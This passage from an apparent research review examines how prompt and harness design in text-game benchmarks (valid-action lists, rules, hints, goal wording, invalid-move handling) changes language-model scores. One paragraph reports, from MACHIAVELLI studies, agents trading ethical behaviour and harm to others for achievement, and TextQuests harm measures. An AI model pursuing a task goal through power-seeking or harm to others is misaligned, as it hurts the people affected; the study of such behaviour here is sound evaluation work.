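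To test whether prompt length was the problem, Lin and colleagues added irrelevant text instead of options. On a question-answering task, up to 7,520 extra tokens never changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by more than two points. On medical diagnoses, the same padding lowered its accuracy by as much as 8.5 points, so length is part of the problem there. The models also favoured options near the top of the list, and as the list grew, they became less likely to choose a correct answer further down. At 160 options, accuracy rose by about 20 points when the model chose within small groups and then among the winners, or when it was asked several times with the options in different orders. Both methods need extra calls to the model.

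The list of available actions in a game can be long. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 15 to 44 options per step in ALFWorld and 3 to 72 in TextWorld.

Order can affect a model's choice even with only two options. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between tools with identical descriptions. For two small OpenAI models, the first tool's share of the choices was 72 points higher. Claude picked the first of two neutrally described tools only 21% of the time. When only one of the tools could do the job, order no longer affected the smallest model's choice. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) found that in simple two-player games, Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever action the prompt named first.

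These biases should do the most harm when a model has no strong reason to prefer one action, as often happens during exploration. Jericho's procedure goes through the templates one after another, so the same kinds of command would keep coming first unless the wrapper shuffled the list at every step. An experimenter can check for a bias by replaying the same seeds with the list in a different order.

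### Models that fail with a list in front of them

A list saves the model from having to find possible commands, but it covers only the next move. Deußer and colleagues gave three models a full list at every step. One was Jev, a commercial model that writes no text and only picks from the options it receives. For the other two, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, the researchers took the option with the highest probability, without letting the model reason first. All three therefore chose without deliberating, and models that reason before they move might do better.

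In ALFWorld, Jev completed 35.1% of 134 games, Qwen 54.5% and Gemma 6.7%. A hand-written expert program completed 90.3%. In TextWorld, Jev completed 42.2% of 90 games, Qwen 51.1% and Gemma 12.2%.

The list left Jev to choose among the actions, and it often chose badly. The option "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" appears only once the player is holding the mug at the microwave. In 14 of 23 heating tasks, Jev never reached the microwave with the right object, so it never saw the option it needed. About 45% of its steps in ALFWorld repeated one of the previous two steps with the same result, even though the history showed the repetition. In TextWorld's cooking games, it often cooked an ingredient in a way the recipe did not call for. The list includes wrong cooking methods as well as the right one because the game accepts them all.

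A fixed menu of commands can expose a different weakness, a model's failure to detect when it is stuck. In BabyAI, Deußer and colleagues used the original prompt, which lists six commands without explaining them. Jev chose "go forward" on 64% of its steps, and after the first step 96% of those moves ran into a wall or an object. A list built by Jericho's test would have dropped "go forward" whenever the way was blocked. The model would then have had to do something else, and the experimenter might never have discovered the problem.

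Jev succeeded in 20.8% of 250 missions without BALROG's instructions, which explain the commands, and 25.6% with them, but most of the loops remained. The 95% uncertainty range for the first figure is 16.0% to 25.6%, so the gain could be due to chance. The instructions also contain tips, so even a real gain might not come from the command descriptions.

Descriptions made a larger difference in FrozenLake, a game about crossing an icy grid without falling into holes. The menu has only four moves, but the player may slip to either side of the chosen direction. Jev reached the goal in 13.4% of 500 games, compared with 6.6% for random moves and 74.8% for the best possible play. It almost always headed straight for the goal, even when the safe move was to steer away from a hole. Stating the right strategy in the prompt did not fix this. The problem largely disappeared only when each option came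 with a list of the squares where the move might end. The wrapper had then already computed the possible results of every move, and the model only had to compare them.

### Adding help to the same games, one step at a time

Few experiments change what the model is told about its actions while keeping the game and the model the same. *AutoHarness* (2026) removed the lists of available moves from some of its 145 text games, so its agents had to work out the legal moves themselves. The paper notes that leaving the lists in gives better results. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), removing the legal moves from a tic-tac-toe prompt lowered the average return from 0.75 to 0.45, though the model was being trained on the game.

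*TALES* doesn't settle whether listing the valid actions helps models that play without training, because its headline results all come from the prompt without the list. The best model without extended reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 75.0 out of 100 on 12 ALFWorld games. Deußer and colleagues' models scored well below that with a full list, but *TALES* used a different model, fewer games and a limit of 100 steps instead of 50.

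Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. They turned ALFWorld's commands into 13 tools, so that "go to drawer 1" became a call to a tool named Go with the drawer as its argument. They tested three models on the same 274 games with three prompts.

The first prompt described each tool in one line, such as "Take an object from a receptacle." The second kept those lines and added the names of the tools that would work in the current state, which the wrapper got from the simulator. This was a weak kind of valid-action list, because it showed the model that Take was available but not what it could take. The third prompt kept the names, replaced the one-line descriptions with much more detailed ones, and added what the player was carrying.

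The table shows the percentage of games each model completed without any training on the task.

| Model | Short descriptions | Valid tool names added | Rich descriptions and carried item added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.1 | 31.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 16.1 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.3 | 3.3 | 13.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that more informative prompts help every model, and that more capable models gain more. The total gains from the first prompt to the third fit this conclusion, at 40.2 points for GPT-5 Mini, 21.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 12.6 for Qwen2.5-3B.

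Adding the tool names raised GPT-5 Mini's success rate by only 2.9 percentage points, from 77 to 85 completed games out of 274. Kim and colleagues could afford to run this model only once per prompt, and a difference of that size is well within the noise. The names raised its success rate on three of the six task types and lowered it on the other three.

Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.7 points, more than doubling its score. This gain is unlikely to be noise, since the figures are averages over three runs that varied by only a point or two. Most of it came from the simplest type of task, putting one object somewhere, where success rose from 19.8% to 44.6%. On tasks that required moving two objects, the model failed every time with or without the names. Qwen2.5-7B may have gained more than GPT-5 Mini because it often could not work out which tools applied, while GPT-5 Mini already could. But the smaller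 Qwen2.5-3B gained just two points, so weaker models do not always gain more.

GPT-5 Mini improved most with the third prompt, which added both the carried item and rich descriptions of the actions. The carried item is a small piece of memory that the model could also have got from the Inventory tool, while the descriptions contain much more information. The description of Take explains that the player must be at the right place, must first open a closed container, and can carry only one object at a time, a rule that models in *TALES* kept missing.

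Some of the descriptions also state how to finish a task. In one type of task, the player must examine an object under a lamp. The short description of the tool Use is "Use an object." The rich one explains that turning on the lamp while holding the object completes this type of task. GPT-5 Mini's success on these tasks rose from 12.9% to 77.4%. The rich description is a hint because it gives part of the solution, and it probably raised the success rate more than the line about the carried item did. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every prompt had both changes or neither.

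Kim and colleagues also did not test rich descriptions without the tool names. Once the descriptions explain when each tool works, the names may add nothing, or they may become more useful. Fully separating the effects of the three kinds of help would take eight prompts, one for each combination.

A further result makes it risky to quote any single figure for the value of a list. Kim and colleagues also renamed the tools, so that Go became NavigateTo and Take became Pickup, and in another version merged the 13 tools into five. The tasks stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B, again without training, completed these percentages of the games:

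| Tools | Short descriptions | Valid tool names added | Rich descriptions and carried item added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 7.4 | 16.1 | 29.0 |
| Longer names | 7.9 | 30.3 | 26.3 |
| Five merged tools | 13.5 | 26.6 | 35.8 |

With the longer tool names, the list alone improved performance by 22.4 points instead of 8.7, so its benefit depended heavily on what the tools were called. With these names, the model also did slightly better with the second prompt than with the third, which means more information did not always help.

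Kim and colleagues add that even their third prompt gives the model less help than most ALFWorld studies do, which list every complete call the game would accept and rarely mention this as an assumption. A model in such a study chooses "take mug 1 from shelf 2" from a list, whereas in *TALES* it has to think of the command, phrase it correctly, and work out why if the command fails.

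## Stating the rules, the goal and hints

A prompt can also state the game's goal and rules and give hints on how to play well. Each of these does part of the task for the model, so the same win can be evidence of quite different abilities, depending on which of them the prompt includes.

### From no help to a walkthrough

An invented text game, used here as an example, is set in the lamp room of a lighthouse, with a red, a white and a blue lever, a painting of a striped flag, and a closed hatch. The hatch opens when the player pulls the levers in the order of the flag's stripes, from top to bottom. One wrong pull resets all three levers. A wrapper could offer eight levels of help, listed here roughly from least to most.

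| Help in the prompt | In the lighthouse | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the description of the room | Work out that the hatch matters, and how to open it |
| Goal | "Open the hatch." | Discover that the levers control the hatch and that their order matters |
| Rules | "Pulling the levers in the right order opens the hatch. A wrong pull resets them." | Find the order |
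| Manual | The rules, the commands, and a page of history that mentions the keeper's flags | Pick out the useful line and connect it to the painting |
| General strategy | "Examine everything before you act, and note what changes." | Turn the advice into useful actions |
| Advice for this game | "The painting shows the order." | Read the flag and pull the levers |
| Worked demonstration | A transcript of someone opening a similar hatch with a different flag | See which parts of the solution carry over |
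| Walkthrough | "Pull blue. Pull white. Pull red." | Follow the instructions |

A model that opens the hatch with no help, or with only the goal, has discovered how the room works. If the prompt states the rules, the test measures how well the model uses them. In the lighthouse the model has to find the right order, while in chess or Sokoban it mostly has to plan. With a walkthrough, the model only has to follow instructions, though it can still lose its place or phrase a command in a way the game rejects.

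The order of the rows is rough. General strategy contains no facts about the game, so it may help less than the rules do, and a demonstration from the same room would in effect be a walkthrough. A win doesn't prove that the model used the ability in the last column. Three levers can be pulled in only six orders, so a model given the rules can try them all without looking at the painting. If the game is well known, the model's training data may have included a walkthrough.

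### What the rules are worth

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the rules of each game, so a prompt that states them removes most of the test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, publishes several ready-made agents, including GuidedLLM, whose prompt contains the rules and strategy for a specific game. ARC Prize warns in the documentation that this template is for education only and "won't generalize to other games". A good score from GuidedLLM would show that a model can act on rules that a person has already worked out. Comparing it with the plain template wouldn't show how much the rules contribute, because GuidedLLM uses OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort by default and the plain template uses the much smaller GPT-4o-mini.

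*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much being told the rules helps models solve grid puzzles that run on ARC-AGI-3's software. The player draws a path from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths count. Each model played the first five levels of eight games, five times per game, under three prompts. The first prompt had no addition. The second added a *rule card*, a plain statement of the game's true rules and winning condition. The third added general advice of the same length, such as testing one idea at a time and dropping a theory once an observation contradicts it. The third prompt served as a control, since a gain from the rule card might otherwise come from the extra text or from encouragement to think. Both additions also explained what each action button does, which players otherwise have to find out.

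The score reaches 100 when a model solves every level in about as few actions as human players needed.

| Model | No addition | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on 22 other games of this kind | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |

With the rules in the prompt, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved every level in all 40 runs, so their difficulty had been finding the rules. The untrained Qwen model scored only one point more with the rules than with general advice, well within the variation between runs. It cleared six of 40 games either way, so finding the rules was not its only difficulty.

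Stating the rules in the prompt helps Opus 5 far more than it helps the untrained Qwen, which is an *interaction effect* between prompt and model. The measured gap between the two models therefore depends on the prompt. Opus 5 leads by 52 points when the rules are hidden and by 88 when the prompt states them.

Training changed how well Qwen could use the card. After training, Qwen scored 27.5 points higher with the true rules than with general advice. Four of the eight test games combine rules that had appeared separately in training, so part of this gain may come from familiarity with those rules.

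The human players had no rule card, and their action counts include the failed attempts they made while working out the rules. Opus 5's 97.8 therefore doesn't mean that it plays as efficiently as a person who knows the rules.

### Manuals and demonstrations in TextAtari

TextAtari tests two kinds of help from further down the table. Every prompt contains a short summary of the game, the goal, the current state in words and the legal actions. Li and colleagues then compared four conditions:

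- **Basic:** the prompt contains nothing more.
- **Obscured names:** the word "item" replaces nouns such as "ghost", "ball" and "paddle" in the observation.
- **Manual:** the prompt adds a summary of the game's manual, at most 300 tokens long, covering the controls, the scoring and how the game ends.
- **Demonstration:** the prompt adds about 400 tokens from a game played by a separate program, which had trained until it reached at least average human level. The extract gives every tenth state and the action the program took there.

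The study tested three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 23 games, with five seeds and 1,000 steps per game. In some runs the models had to choose an action straight away, in some they had to reason step by step first, and in some they also reviewed their earlier episodes.

Manuals and demonstrations gave the most consistent gains, more than doubling scores on average. But the starting scores were so low that the models still stayed below 10% of human performance in over 90% of cases. A model that goes from 2% to 4% of human level, for example, has doubled its score. The best set-up came close to or slightly exceeded a human score in only two tasks. Step-by-step reasoning and self-review helped in some games and with some models but not in others.

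The design may have limited how much the extra knowledge could help. The demonstration leaves out nine of every ten moves, which matters in games that depend on timing. When a prompt approaches the model's length limit, the harness discards the oldest background messages, which could include the manual. At about five observations per second, 1,000 steps cover little more than three minutes of play, while a human game of Pitfall can last 20 minutes. If the human scores come from full games, some of the shortfall is due to the short runs.

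The obscured condition removes information as well as the associations of familiar words. If a ghost and a piece of fruit both become "item", the model can no longer tell from their names which one to avoid. A drop in score could therefore mean that the model relied on what it knew about ghosts, or that it had less information. The model may also still recognise the game, because the opening summary stays unchanged.

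### Clue booklets in TextQuests

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more generous kind of help on 25 text adventures by Infocom, the company behind *Zork*. Each model played every game once without clues and once with the complete text of the game's official hint booklet, for up to 500 steps per run. Even the run without clues included the printed material that came in the game's box, because some puzzles depend on it, so the model already had roughly a manual's worth of help.

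The booklets answer players' questions with increasingly explicit hints. For the control panel at the dam in *Zork I*, the first hint is that the player can turn the bolt, the second is that turning it requires the wrench, and the third is that the panel must be active. A person can stop reading after the first hint, while the model gets all three at once. The model still has to work out which hint applies, when to use it and what to type.

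Phan and colleagues measured progress as the share of a game's essential checkpoints that the model reached. The table includes seven of the 22 models they tested.

| Model | Progress without clues (%) | Progress with clues (%) | Games finished with clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 0 |
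| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 42.1 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 0 |

Without clues, no model finished any game. Playing longer made much less difference than the clues. GPT-5 reached 70.0% after 500 steps with clues, compared with 41.2% without them, even with 300 more steps.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini scored within a point of one another without the booklet, but up to 28 points apart with it. Adding the booklet also moved GPT-5 mini from behind GPT-4.1 to ahead of it. With the booklet, scores also depend on how well a model finds the relevant hint in a long document and applies it, and the models differ widely in that ability. Each game was run only once per condition, so differences of a few points could be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for a 28-point gap averaged over 25 games.

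Even GPT-5 finished only 5 of the 25 games when given the booklets. Some common failures had little to do with puzzles. As the history grew, models acted as if they had picked up objects they had never taken. In *Wishbringer*, most models failed to get back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own history.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but hints still affect newer ones. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses written puzzles instead of games. In a set of 255, 40 came with hints from the person who posted the puzzle. Removing the hints lowered accuracy on those 40 by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints. On the other 215 puzzles, where the prompt was identical in both runs, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, but that figure understates the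 noise in the smaller group. Between 9 and 13 of the 215 puzzles went from solved to unsolved, and between 9 and 13 went the other way. That corresponds to about two puzzles in 40 each way, while the losses from removing hints were only about four and six puzzles.

An experimenter can also hold hints back until the model needs them. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games that models play through the screen, cut complete walkthroughs into pieces and gave the model a piece only after it had made no progress for a set number of steps. In one case, the model still did not reach the first milestone with this help. Holding hints back preserves more of the test, because the model has to solve whatever it can alone. But two models then receive different amounts of help, so a fair comparison has to report how many hints each used.

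### Tips that a model writes for itself

A language model can write the advice itself. In *Introspective Tips* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a model that failed a TextWorld game wrote a few short tips, and the prompt for its next attempt included them. If it failed again, it had to write better tips, this time with a list of the actions that had led to failure. In other versions, the model compared its own play with an expert's, or drew tips from several games so that the tips would apply to new ones.

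Chen and colleagues distinguish tips from *reflections*, in which a model analyses what went wrong in one particular attempt. In their example, an agent plays two cooking games with different recipes. A tip from the first game, that the stove is for frying, helps in the second. A reflection about potatoes doesn't apply to the new recipe, and the agent fails to check the cookbook. BALROG's cooking prompt includes the fact about the stove, so a model tested there is told what Chen and colleagues' agent had to learn.

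With tips from 48 recorded games, the language model agent did better on unseen games of the highest difficulty than an earlier learning program trained for 100,000 episodes. That comparison overstates the benefit of the tips, because the language model had already learned a good deal about kitchens before it played. A fairer comparison is with the same model without tips.

Later experiments are less encouraging about self-written advice. The self-reviews in TextAtari gave inconsistent results, perhaps partly because of how the prompt was worded. After every episode, even the model's best game so far, the prompt stated that the model had been unsuccessful and asked it to find the mistakes behind the failure and plan around them.

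In Ning and colleagues' harness, the model keeps a list of rules for the length of one game and can add or remove rules at every turn. During training, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to keep a smaller share of the rules it had written. A 9-billion-parameter version continued to keep most of its rules, including ones that didn't help, and its scores did not improve. The researchers also tried giving extra credit in training for rules that stayed on the list until the end of a successful episode. This worked no better than a simpler scheme, and they suggest this is because wrong rules can survive too.

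An incorrect note can hurt an agent's play more than having no note. In Entropic Thoughts' *Getting an LLM to Play Text Adventures*, a blogger's account of trials mainly with Claude models, the model's notes sometimes listed an essential object as carried when the game reported that it wasn't. The model followed its notes and repeated the same two actions. Making it keep a log of its recent actions prevented many of these loops.

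### Naming the goal

A prompt can direct the model toward a goal that differs from what the benchmark scores. TextQuests' prompt states that the goal is to finish the game, then gives the maximum score. Many of these games award points for exploration as well as progress, so Phan and colleagues count checkpoints instead. A model that pursued points could spend its 500 steps on side rooms and reach fewer checkpoints, even if it earned a high game score.

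A goal can also omit what counts as success. Some BabyAI missions require the agent to go to an object, and the mission ends when the agent faces it. Deußer and colleagues point out that the original prompt does not state this, because its designers wrote it for agents that would learn from rewards. A model without such training might keep trying to step onto the object. The richer tool descriptions in ALFWorld added a similar missing detail, that turning on the lamp completes the task.

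If the prompt names no goal, the model has to infer one, which tests another ability. Entropic Thoughts settled on a prompt that names no goal and asks the model to write down its main goal at every turn. In *9:05*, a short and very easy game, an early phone call reveals that the character is late for work, and the model sensibly decided to get there. Under an earlier prompt, which let the model choose what to remember, weaker models would not leave a gold watch on the floor when the character had to undress for a shower. Finding a good place for the watch gradually became their main goal.

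A prompt can also state the scoring rule. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, the general advice included a reminder that every action counts and that solving a level in fewer actions earns a higher score. With this advice, Opus 5 cleared 34 games instead of 30, but its efficiency rating fell from 0.74 to 0.72. GPT-6 Astra cleared 30 games instead of 25, and its rating fell from 0.87 to 0.81. The reminder did not visibly improve efficiency, although the extra levels may have been harder, and the rest of the advice changed at the same time.

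The MACHIAVELLI text games seem well suited to studying goals because they measure several outcomes of the same playthrough. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that labels on the available actions record points and achievements as well as power-seeking, ethical violations and harm to others. An agent can therefore do well on its stated goal and badly on something the prompt never mentioned. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, agents trained only for reward achieved the most and behaved unethically most often, and GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between achievement and ethical behavior. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of a goal's wording, because agents trained for reward differ from language models in many other ways.

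TextQuests reports a related measure, the total harm a model does during a game, but its prompt does not mention this measure. With the clue booklets, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average harm rose from 15.9 to 25.6, while o3's fell from 18.7 to 17.2. The stated goal was the same in both runs. A model that gets further in a game has more chances to do harm, so a change in harm doesn't necessarily mean that the model was trying to do something different.

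A direct test would keep the model, game, seeds and harness fixed and change only the sentence that states the goal. One prompt would ask the model to finish the game, another would ask it to earn as many points as possible, and a third would leave the goal out. The experimenter would score every run on both checkpoints and points, which TextQuests' games already supply. If the second prompt raised points and lowered checkpoints, the wording would have changed the model's aim without changing its ability.

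### When extra text gets in the way

Models sometimes treat an example in the prompt as an instruction. The first version of Entropic Thoughts' prompt used "ENTER DOOR" to show how to write a command. For a long time, the models avoided plain commands such as "go south" and tried to enter the southern door to the bathroom instead. One model wrote in its reasoning that the prompt had asked it to enter a door. The behaviour stopped once the example was gone. This is one person's observation, not a controlled experiment, but the model's stated reason and the effect of removing the example both suggest that the example caused the behaviour.

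Correct information about one part of a task can draw effort away from another. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of agents running on Gemma-4-31B in a game based on Craftax. A guide to the game's progression raised their general progress from 7.1% to 10.1%, but they hardly coordinated. Adding rules for joint actions, and cues during play showing when a target needed several agents, raised the coordination score from 0.7% to 8.8%, but general progress fell back to 7.3%. The agents may have spent steps on teamwork instead of gathering and crafting. The longer prompt could also have hurt them, and the experiment had no control text of equal length to rule that out.

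Giving the trained Qwen model the true rules had a similar side effect in Ning and colleagues' puzzles. The share of its replies that contained no plan rose from 2% to 57%, because it reasoned about the rules until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Its score still tripled, and the rules might have helped even more with a higher limit, so the figure of 47.7 partly reflects the limit.

Familiar names can be misleading hints when a game departs from the real world. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games about working out hidden rules, compared ordinary names with meaningless ones such as "vrel_A" and "korv_Z". Each object had a distinct name, which avoids the problem with TextAtari's "item". The rules deliberately contradict common associations, so a large enemy may require a small weapon. Ordinary names gave no reliable advantage in these games, but they would probably help in a game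 that follows common sense.

Some hints have little effect. Entropic Thoughts paused games, wrote a hint into the model's notes as if the model had thought of it, and resumed play. The model usually tried the new idea once or twice, then returned to whatever it had been stuck on. A low score with hints can therefore mean that the model barely used them, and the experimenter has to read the transcripts to find out.

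## Reading the reply and handling invalid moves

Models often write several paragraphs of reasoning before they name an action. The wrapper needs a way to find the action in that text and a rule for replies it can't use.

### From text to action

Most wrappers take four steps. Suppose a model is playing a board game whose squares have names such as "e5":

1. The prompt states how the answer must look, for example `{"move": "e5"}` at the end of the reply.
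2. The wrapper searches the reply for this pattern and extracts the move.
3. It matches the extracted text to one of the game's commands, so that "E5" with a capital letter still counts as "e5".
4. It checks whether the game would accept that command in the current position.

*Create an LLM Harness*, Kaggle's guide to writing wrappers for the games on its competition website, recommends using the last answer when a reply contains two in the right format, because models often write a draft and then revise it.

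A wrapper can do more damage if it also searches the model's reasoning for a move. In an example from Kaggle's companion guide to reviewing harnesses, a model writes that it considered g8 but went with h8. If h8 is illegal, the wrapper finds "g8" in the text and plays the move that the model had rejected. The model's history then includes a move it never chose. In an archive of 2,008 games of Havannah, a board game, wrappers substituted a move after an illegal answer 7,477 times, across 74% of the games. Kaggle found this flaw in 17 harnesses. The first guide forbids such searches, although its closing checklist still includes one.

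Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, the code written for Kaggle's tournaments between models, can use a second language model to extract the answer. It also matches moves loosely. If a chess move is ambiguous, for instance because two knights can reach the same square, the code picks one of the possible moves at random, so the player may get credit or blame for a move the wrapper chose.

### Three ways a move can go wrong

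A *malformed* reply contains no answer in the required format. This may happen because the model is bad at following instructions, the reply hit a length limit, or the wrapper is too strict.

An *illegal* move has the right format but breaks the rules of the game. In *Game Arena*, a report on the Kaggle tournaments, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe frequent cases in which a model playing chess was in check and proposed a move that left its king under attack. Such errors suggest that the model doesn't know the rules or has lost track of the position.

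A legal move can also be useless. When Jev repeatedly walked into the same wall in BabyAI, the game accepted every "go forward". The repetition suggests poor planning or a failure to notice that nothing had changed.

Whether a useless move counts as illegal depends on the game. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, counts walking into a wall in Sokoban as an illegal move. The same mistake would not raise the illegal-move rate in a set-up that treats it as legal but useless.

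Counting each type of invalid reply separately helps to locate a weakness. In *LLM CHESS*, the software couldn't read or act on 62.1% of the invalid replies, and the other 37.9% were illegal chess moves. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) breaks down illegal moves by type of position in Ludo, a dice game in which players race their pieces to a finish. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the roll would carry a piece past the finishing square. It probably got that one rule wrong. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tests listing the legal actions separately from choosing a good one.

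### What happens after an unusable reply

The harshest policy is to end the game. In ARC Prize's reference agent, any reply that doesn't exactly match an action name raises an error and ends the game. A model with an independent 1% chance of a format error at each step would get through 100 steps only 37% of the time.

Many harnesses let the model try again. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), where models have to discover a hidden rule, a model that gives a malformed reply gets up to three more attempts, which don't count as turns. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also allow three retries in chess, and the model loses the game if all three fail. They tell the model that its move was invalid, but not why.

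Google DeepMind's code supports three kinds of retry. It can resend the prompt unchanged, add a notice that the last move was illegal, or add both the notice and an explanation of which rule the move broke. The documentation recommends the notice alone. An explanation gives the model more help because it may teach the model a rule it didn't know. Kaggle recommends different messages for different errors. After a malformed reply, the message should restate the format, and after an illegal move, it should quote the move and ask for a legal one.

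Gumaan tested whether error messages work on small models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Two of them played Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, always choosing the most likely next token, so the same prompt produced the same reply. When the harness sent the original prompt again, 94% of failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failed move. This fell to 72% when the prompt included the failed move and an error message, and to 71% when it also told the model not to repeat failed moves. Blocking the failed moves almost eliminated the repeats, but the share of illegal moves only fell from 81% to 79%, because the models played other illegal moves instead.

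A separate test by Gumaan casts some doubt on Kaggle's advice to quote the illegal move. All three models tested were more likely to repeat a failed move when the error message quoted it. Larger models may well behave differently, so this test alone is not enough to decide whether to quote illegal moves to a leading model.

A third policy is to play a fallback action. BALROG (Paglieri et al.) combines this with feedback. When an action is invalid, the wrapper sends the model an error message, plays a default move, such as a step north, and logs the event. The game continues, and the log shows how often this happened. The default move still uses up a turn, and it may do harm, since a step north in NetHack can lead into a monster.

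The best default action depends on the game. In the Kaggle poker tournament, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check if there is no bet to answer and a fold otherwise. In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and discussion, a player whose replies remain unreadable forfeits the turn.

The wrapper can also play a random legal move, which is one of ARC Prize's suggestions for making an agent more robust. The model then gets credit for moves it didn't choose, and a model that never produced a usable reply would match the random baseline.

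Replacing an invalid reply with a random legal move can be better than the model's own play. For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) wrote a new strategy game, hexfolk, so that no model could have seen it in training. Players can take several actions per turn, such as moving units or researching technologies, before ending it. If an action is invalid, the wrapper ends the turn. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, gave invalid replies in 98% of their decisions, so they hardly acted, and each lost all 50 of its games against a random player. If the wrapper had played random legal moves instead, the models would have played almost the same way as their opponent and would probably have won about half of the decided games.

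### One transcript under three policies

An invented card game shows how much the policy can matter. In each of ten rounds, the player receives four new cards, plays one, and scores the number on it. Naming a card that isn't in the hand is illegal. Since every round has a new hand, one mistake doesn't affect later rounds. The model's first replies earn these points:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
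|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 7 | 9 | 8 | illegal | 6 | 9 | 10 | illegal | 8 | 7 |

Suppose that, if the wrapper allows a retry, the model plays a 9 in round 4 and a 7 in round 8.

| Policy | What happens in rounds 4 and 8 | Final score | Points per legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeit | The game ends in round 4 | 24 | 8.0 |
| Fallback | The wrapper passes, which earns nothing | 64 | 8.0 |
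| Retry | The model plays the 9 and the 7 | 80 | 8.0 |

A second model that always plays legally but averages 6 points per card would score 60 under every policy. It would beat the first model easily under the forfeit rule and lose to it under the other two. The first model chooses its legal cards equally well in all three cases, so only the treatment of its two errors changes the ranking.

In most games, the effects would spread further. A missed turn in chess or NetHack changes the position, and every later decision with it.

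### AutoHarness: code that checks the moves

A model can also write software that catches its own illegal moves. *AutoHarness*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, opens by reporting that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition. The paper doesn't explain how this figure was calculated.

The figure also doesn't mean that the model would have avoided 78% of its losses by playing legally. In the later Kaggle tournament, which tested other models, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that players needed more retries against stronger opponents. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. So weak players tended to make illegal moves late, when they were often already losing.

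In *AutoHarness*, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes two functions in Python. One proposes a legal action for a given board, and the other checks whether a given action is legal. The method improves them by trial and error:

1. The code plays in ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps, until it makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. The system collects up to five of the failed steps, along with the game's error messages.
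3. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the failures and rewrites the code. If the checker approved a move that the game rejected, the model revises both functions. If the checker had correctly rejected the move, it revises only the function that proposes moves.
4. The system keeps the different versions in a tree and chooses which one to improve next, balancing versions that work well against less explored ones.

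Training stops when every move is legal or time runs out. It took an average of 14.5 rounds, although chess needed 64.

The finished code can serve as a *filter*, which produces legal moves for the model to rank, or as a *verifier*, which checks the model's move and prompts it again with a warning if the move is illegal. In a third version, the code chooses every move without calling the language model.

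The experiments used 145 one- and two-player games from TextArena, a collection of text games, and excluded those that consist of free conversation. There are fewer than 145 distinct games, since 13 are versions of the dice game Pig and nine are versions of the number puzzle 2048. On new seeds, the code had a 100% legal action rate in all 145.

To see whether the verifier improved play, the researchers tested it on 16 two-player and 16 one-player games. In the two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. The one-player results were as follows, with rewards between 0 and 1:

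| Player | Average reward in 16 one-player games |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 0.844 |
| Code alone | 0.870 |

The code that played alone was refined using rewards as well as move legality, over an average of 89.4 rounds. It cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of the two GPT-5.2 versions cost about $640. Its lead over GPT-5.2 at high effort is less clear than the averages suggest, because GPT-5.2 did better in five games and worse in three, and played each game only five times.

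About two thirds of the verifier's average gain over plain Gemini 2.5 Flash came from Peg Jump and Rush Hour, the two games in which the plain model had most often played illegal moves. In Peg Jump, the share of legal moves rose from 68% to 98%, and the average reward from 0.325 to 0.782. This pattern is good evidence that illegal moves had been lowering the model's rewards. Smaller differences in single games mean little. For example, the reward in Bandit, a gambling game, fell from 0.398 to 0.208 even though the share of legal moves stayed the same.

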